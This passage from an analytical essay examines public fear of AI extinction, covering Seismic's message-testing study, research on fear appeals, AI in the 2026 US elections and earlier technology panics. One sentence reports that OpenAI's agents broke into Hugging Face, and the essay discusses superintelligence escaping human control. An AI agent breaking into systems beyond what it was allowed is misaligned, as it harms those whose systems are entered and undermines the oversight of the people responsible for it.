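MaxDiff makes people choose between messages, which is useful because people who rate messages separately often give them all high marks. But it measures only how well messages do relative to each other. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the scores across all messages must sum to zero. One theme would have come last even if every message had moved people strongly. The test therefore cannot show that warnings of extinction fail to move people.

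The researchers also did not measure actions such as petitions or letters. They asked people which messages were compelling, and AI Impacts' dummy argument about music showed that such answers are a doubtful stand-in for real effects. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

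Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, did so badly that without it the theme would have averaged about zero. A different set of extinction messages might have done better or worse.

The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in the detailed results.

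Seismic is an advocacy group looking for a campaign strategy, which is a reason for caution about its results. However, its staff take extinction seriously, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger brought people like themselves into the movement, so they had little reason to want those warnings to do badly in the test. The larger problem is that the test took place nine months before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. AI takeover may seem less abstract now.

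### Why might extinction messages do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, none of which their experiment tested.

**People avoid thinking about death.** This explanation comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world. But the children theme did well, even though focus groups on it kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about inequality, which doesn't threaten anyone's life. In a project published in 2022, 21 laboratories tried to repeat one of the theory's classic experiments and found little sign of the effect.

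Many experiments have found that people underestimate exponential growth. If a system's abilities double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years, which few people would guess without calculating it. Someone who expects steady progress may think superintelligence is centuries away. But fast growth would also threaten jobs sooner, so this bias cannot easily explain why jobs ranked first and extinction last. And 64% of Americans already think AI is developing too fast.

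**People need something they can relate to themselves.** This explanation fits better, since most people have had a job and know a child. But people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though few of them can have been worried about their own careers. They may have been thinking of their families or the country. In 1981, Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet showed that American voters respond more to the state of the national economy than to their own finances. Being easy to picture may matter more for a message than being about the reader.

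### What research on fear adds

Psychologists have studied *fear appeals*, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, since the 1950s. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some with gruesome pictures. The more frightening booklets made students more concerned, but didn't get more of them vaccinated. But about 28% of students who received a map to the health centre and help planning a visit got the injection, compared with 3% of the other students.

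In 1992, Kim Witte built the best-known modern theory on findings like this. She argued that people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they believe that something can be done and that they can do it. Otherwise, they reduce their fear by denying the danger or thinking about something else. The belief that one can do something useful is called *efficacy*.

In a 2015 meta-analysis, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals had a positive average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If scores are normally distributed, about 61% of people who saw a fear appeal would score above the average person who did not. Messages that also told people what they could do worked better. They found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the claim that people simply reject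 frightening messages. A smaller 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues was less favourable. It covered only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, and in those experiments, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

Most of this research concerns health, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or quitting smoking. Individuals can't protect themselves from human extinction in this way. Preventing it depends on governments and companies, so people have to believe that political action would help and that enough others would join in. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota quoted by the Los Angeles Times, mentioned *The Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

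A warning that "everyone dies" can therefore frighten people without moving them to act if it doesn't include a step that seems worth taking. The voters who opposed data centers could act by casting a ballot. Their success fits the theory, but they were also objecting to a local nuisance, and either the chance to vote or the nuisance could have been enough.

Researchers could improve on Seismic's test by giving one group a warning about extinction alone and a second group the same warning with a specific request, such as writing to a senator about a named bill. A third group would get the same request with a message about jobs instead. The researchers would then count the letters each group sent.

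### The case for talking about extinction plainly

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs, children and relationships. They expect this to make AI matter more to voters, who would then demand rules that also reduce the larger dangers. Even if their results are correct, there are several reasons to doubt this prediction.

Different fears lead to different laws. Mamo suggested training programmes for workers and possible rules about layoffs caused by AI. These measures could help millions of people without making a superintelligence any less likely to escape control. At the same event, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. Campaigners who want a limit on superintelligence will eventually have to ask for one and explain why.

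If people who mainly fear extinction talk only about jobs, the public may later feel misled, and trust in everyone who works on AI is already low. Critics who say the warnings hide another motive would also be partly right. Campaigners could avoid this by talking about both dangers, and the Zurich headline experiments suggest that this would not make audiences care less about immediate harms.

A movement also doesn't need to persuade the average voter first. Messages that appeal to most people get the highest MaxDiff scores, but organisers often depend on a small number of people who will go to meetings for years. A message that turns five people out of 100 into activists and has no effect on the rest could be more useful than one that all 100 find fairly compelling. Seismic's scores don't show whether the extinction messages had such an effect.

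Recent polling gives some support to plain speaking. In the October 2026 AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the workforce. By that measure, fear of losing control was as strong a reason for government action as fear for jobs. This doesn't contradict the MaxDiff ranking, because people could rate both highly. "Under human control" is also a much gentler phrase than "extinction", and it may be a good way to explain the danger without starting there.

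### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers about AI for several years, but Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to want it slowed down. In the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible. In October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

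Part of that difference comes from the questions. The 2024 poll described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which may have appealed especially to Republicans. But in Politico's September poll, 58% of Kamala Harris's voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's. The same share of each group was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, so they seem to disagree more about what to do about AI than about how dangerous it is.

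Trump has opposed slowing down AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. His voters may agree with the argument, or they may adopt his view because they trust him. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz used surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly and found that voters often adopt the positions of politicians they already support. If Democratic leaders campaign for a slowdown and Republican leaders campaign against it, the gap between their voters could grow, as it did on climate change.

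However, few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, and 67% disapprove of Trump's performance on it. Republicans are divided on data centers, with 55% telling Quinnipiac they would oppose one in their community, compared with 76% of independents and 85% of Democrats.

### Did AI matter in the elections of November 2026?

Voters decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

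The 40 victories are not a national vote against AI. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation of business, notes in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio. The restrictions ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where somebody has already organised a campaign, but opposition extended beyond those places. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data center in Gallup's May poll, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed.

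The survey researchers behind Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) asked 1,000 adults about data centers in August, and asked them to explain any opposition in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other harm to quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
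| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI also shaped people's views of data centers, and the exit polls fit his view. According to CBS News, voters who believed AI would do more harm than good opposed having a data center nearby, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. A person could dislike AI first and complain about its water use later. But hardly anyone in the August survey seems to have opposed data centers to prevent extinction.

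Democrats won control of Congress, and the August survey suggests that data centers may have helped. Among opponents of data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, so Democrats' dislike of data centers doesn't fully explain it. But it doesn't prove that data centers changed votes, because people who were angry with Trump for another reason might have turned against both his party and a technology he promoted. In the exit poll, most Republican voters opposed a local data center but still voted Republican.

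Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe several Democrats who won after campaigning against data centers, including Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. They also mention that national political conditions were strongly unfavorable to Republicans. Democrats won in unlikely places that year, so some of these candidates would probably have won without talking about AI.

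Political spending doesn't show whether fear of AI turns into political demand either. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares two groups. Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, wants stricter rules and spent over $63 million. (It is unrelated to the London polling firm of the same name.) Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and spent at least $54 million.

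Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won (59%), as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future (85%). Leading the Future's rate was higher mainly because it supported many candidates in safe seats. The groups' most expensive direct fight was a primary in which Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, but he lost.

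Extinction came up in the campaign. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that their own products could end humanity. He presented the warning as a reason to resent the rich. The exit polls don't show that fear of extinction by itself moved many votes.

### Do officials respond to public concern?

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied hundreds of changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often on issues that attracted more attention. Opinion may not have caused all of those policy changes, because politicians also influence what the public thinks.

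In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no separate effect on policy once they accounted for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agree on most policies, which makes their influence hard to separate. Wealthy donors support both sides of the AI debate, so the finding doesn't predict which side will win.

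Strong support in polls is not enough to pass a law. In April 2013, four months after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, about 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favour of a compromise bill, but it failed because it needed 60 votes. Opponents of gun control were fewer, but more of them treated the issue as a reason to vote for or against a senator. The 86% who support AI safety standards have not yet shown that they would vote on that issue.

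The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business lobbies do best when the public isn't paying attention, because they can then settle technical questions with officials in private. Trippenbach and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that AI has to become a more prominent issue before regulation can succeed.

By that standard, there were some signs of change in 2026. Mamo noticed that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania grew more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor, who later endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's political groups changed tactics in response to a backlash from both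 parties.

Politicians have promised more since the vote. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive Democrats in the House, wants the new majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has threatened many subpoenas. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. He may be right, but members have so far heard mostly complaints about data centers, jobs and the power of technology companies. Those complaints could lead to hearings and a law on electricity prices without leading to any limit on superintelligence.

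Trump could also veto any federal law. Leading the Future's spokesman has already reminded reformers that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That gives the industry an advantage even when most voters disagree with it, because it needs to persuade only 41 senators to block a bill.

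## Is this fear like earlier fears of new technology?

The fear of superintelligence is only partly like earlier fears of new technology. People have worried about nearly every new medium, from novels to smartphones, and many of those worries now look exaggerated. But some earlier alarms about technology were justified, and many people still feared genetically modified food and nuclear power decades after both had become familiar. The fear of superintelligence also differs from most media scares in that many of the people who voice it build the technology.

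### The cycle of technology panics

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on several hundred children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared their habit to an alcoholic's drinking. Many parents today would be very happy for their children to listen to radio plays instead of using their phones.

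The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this case and others to argue that societies keep repeating the same *technology panic*, a period of intense public worry about a particular technology. In Greek myth, Sisyphus has to push a boulder uphill forever because it always rolls back down. Orben's cycle has four stages:

1. A technology spreads, and people blame it for a problem that already troubles them, such as youth crime or depression.
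2. Politicians take up the worry, which lets them appear as protectors of children, and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology. They ask again whether the new one is addictive or makes children violent.
4. The research comes too slowly to guide policy. Then a newer technology arrives, and the cycle restarts.

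Orben finds this pattern in the reactions to radio, comic books, television, video games and social media, and finds similar worries about novels in the eighteenth century. In 1954, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for children's bad behaviour. His work helped bring in restrictions, but teenagers remained aggressive, and later critics blamed video games and song lyrics.

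The theory predicts that a panic will end when people find something newer to worry about, whether or not research has reassured them. Worries that chatbots are addictive or make children lonely fit this pattern well. The fear of extinction fits less well, since the panic over comics, for example, involved no such fear. Critics in a typical panic also fear for other people, such as children, and assume they are immune themselves, whereas researchers who warn that AI could kill everyone believe they are at risk too.

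### Calling it a panic does not refute it

Some writers cite past panics about technology to argue against new fears. A podcast page from the think tank ITIF, *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), blames "generations of fear mongers" for attacks on everything from bicycles to email. *Avoiding Irrelevance* argues that early concerns about a technology have repeatedly proved inflated, and then inaccurate once most people use it. The editorial *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change* places AI on the same path as writing and the Industrial Revolution.

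A long record of false alarms would be some evidence against a new one, but people who collect amusing old fears tend to leave out the ones that came true. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and others warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. Drivers got used to leaded petrol, which went on poisoning people for decades. In 2013 Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alarms that critics had called false and found that only four clearly were false. Many of the others concerned real dangers, and for some the evidence was still incomplete.

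The historical record is even less useful for judging the risk of extinction. If a technology had killed everyone, no historians would be left to record it, so historians will always find that humanity survived every past technology, however high the risk was.

Orben expects that somebody will sooner or later invent a seriously harmful technology, and she wants researchers to recognise it faster. She also cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time people can see what harm a technology does, they depend on it too much to change it easily. If a fear is correct, waiting to see whether it fades can therefore leave people with a harmful technology that is hard to change.

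*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* argues that some concerns about AI may fade, as privacy worries about early portable cameras did, while others are real but not new, such as blackmail with faked videos. Losing control of a superintelligence fits neither group, because it would be new and, if it happened, people could not simply get used to it.

### Recombinant DNA: scientists who stopped their own work

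In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms into what they called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, the laboratories complied.

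In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but that some experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

The experts disagreed at first. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to believe the danger was exaggerated, while the biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought his colleagues were being reckless. But researchers could test part of the fear. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium, it died out in their guts within days. Most biologists came to think the risk was smaller than they had feared, and the government began to relax its rules at the end of the decade.

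There is little polling from before Asilomar, so it is hard to tell how the scientists' warning about their own work changed public opinion. It did alarm some people. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study them. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research continue with extra safeguards, and the city agreed. In a 1986 survey for the US Congress, about half of Americans thought the products of genetic engineering could well be a serious danger, but about two-thirds expected it to improve life.

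AI researchers know the precedent of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar to draw up principles for AI. But Paul Berg, who helped organize the 1975 conference, wrote in 2008 that most scientists doing recombinant DNA research in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak without worrying about commercial interests. AI companies have far more to lose from a pause than those scientists did. Researchers also cannot check whether superintelligence is harmless through a small trial on volunteers.

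### Modified food: doubt that outlasted expert agreement

The alarm over genetically modified (GM) food came mainly from environmental groups, consumer campaigners and a few dissenting scientists, and much less from biologists in general. British supermarkets began selling clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and it sold well. In 1998, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society judged his work flawed, but supermarkets had stopped selling the purée by the end of 1999. In this case, fear grew after the product became available instead of fading as people got used to it.

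Scientists broadly agree that the GM foods on sale are safe. In 2014, Pew found that 88% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM foods were generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. In 2018, more than two decades after GM crops reached the American market, 49% of American adults thought GM food was worse for health than other food, up from 39% in 2016.

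More information about safety might not change many minds. In 2016, Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 64% of the Americans they surveyed opposed GM food, and that 71% of these opponents would ban it whatever the risks and benefits. Many Americans also believe that AI in science crosses a forbidden boundary, and that belief could be just as hard to change with data.

Official reassurance can also damage trust in government. In *How risk communication affects public trust in government*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave 369 Chinese students one of three texts about GM food: a neutral one, one about technological risks, or a story in which the West uses it to harm China. The conspiracy story made readers more worried and more eager for strict controls. In a second experiment, participants trusted the government more when they thought it was restricting GM food and less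 when they thought it was promoting it. Chinese students may expect more protection from their government than people elsewhere do, so the result may not hold in other countries.

GM food is a poor model for superintelligence in one important respect. The public disagrees with most scientists about GM food, but experts are divided about superintelligence, so the public has no consensus to reject.

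### Nuclear weapons and *The Day After*

Nuclear weapons are closer to superintelligence in this respect, because some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb were among the first to warn about it. Experts agreed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe but disagreed bitterly about whether more weapons made it less likely.

The most closely studied warning about nuclear war is *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million people watched it on 20 November 1983, according to Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*. Campaigners for a *nuclear freeze*, a halt to the arms race, held viewing parties in the hope of winning recruits, while conservatives predicted hysteria. Doctors cleared their schedules to help distressed viewers, but the telephone hotlines stayed mostly quiet. A George Washington University poll showed no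 change in support for the freeze. (Up to eight in ten Americans had already supported one in 1982, so there was little room for an increase.)

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes random telephone surveys made before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*, on the same evening. Views of weapons and nuclear war changed little. The only surprise was a rise in support for President Reagan, whose arms policy the campaigners had hoped to weaken.

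Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects. They surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, nuclear war was more prominent in respondents' minds, and they thought they were less likely to survive one. They also felt less able to help prevent it, but were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities. The survey did not check whether they did.

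The two studies are compatible because they covered different questions over different periods. Many of Schofield and Pavelchak's effects also appeared in people who had not seen the film, which suggests that the publicity mattered. The evening surveys would have missed such effects because people questioned just before the broadcast had already lived through weeks of controversy. But other events during the longer gap could also have contributed. Three days after the broadcast, new American missiles began arriving in West Germany and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks.

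Other polls suggest that events frightened people more than the film did. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) compares surveys in which the share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose from 51% in June 1983 to 59% in late September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In December, after the film, it was 60%. Even then, only 18% named nuclear war as the country's main problem, while 52% named the economy. Many people today likewise fear AI but seldom rank it among their most important issues.

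A warning can matter without changing public opinion if it reaches somebody powerful. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film The Day After left him "greatly depressed". Overpeck points out that he still sent the missiles to Europe, but four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that removed them. Nobody can say how much the film contributed to that decision.

### What reactor accidents did

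Nuclear power shows how quickly opinion of a familiar technology can change. In CBS News polls, 69% of Americans approved of building more nuclear power plants in 1977. Approval fell to 46% after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and to 34% in 1986 after the much worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union.

The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation and killed nobody outright, but it damaged trust. The plant's operator played down the accident in its early statements, and a presidential commission later criticised both the operator and the government regulator.

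Support has since recovered, though not steadily. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 54% in 2023. The low point came five years after the Fukushima accident, when petrol was cheap and Americans had less reason to want new sources of energy. Support for a technology can therefore change without a change in fear.

### Where superintelligence fits

None of the earlier cases matches superintelligence in every respect:

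| Case | Did its makers raise the alarm? | Did experts agree about the danger? | Had anything like the worst case happened? | Did the public use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Not at first | No | Not yet |
| Modified food | Seldom | Mostly, that it was small | No | Yes, often unknowingly |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, about the destruction | Yes, on a smaller scale | No |
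| Superintelligence | Yes | No | No | No, but they use chatbots |

The fear of recombinant DNA in 1975 is the closest match, but the pause in that research required hardly anyone outside a laboratory to give anything up. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI, and many would notice if its development stopped. Daily use may also make the danger harder to imagine, since a chatbot that helps with homework does not look like an early version of something that could kill everyone. People had no harmless version of nuclear weapons at home, and they had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

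Americans' view of AI scientists did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. This counts against the idea that distrust fades quickly, as fear of AI should if it were mainly a reaction to novelty, though opinions of scientists are not the same as fear of extinction. The result doesn't refute Orben's theory, because no newer technology has yet replaced AI as the main worry.

A longer and more direct test gives a clearer result: the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of human extinction rose almost fivefold between 2022 and 2026, while AI was becoming an everyday tool. Familiarity may have reassured some people, but other influences, probably including the summer's incidents, evidently had a stronger effect.

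The fear could still fade as a new generation grows up. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. So far, younger Americans are more negative about AI than older ones, the opposite of what that finding might suggest. But even today's 20-year-olds were about 16 when ChatGPT came out, so a fair test will have to wait for children who cannot remember life without it.
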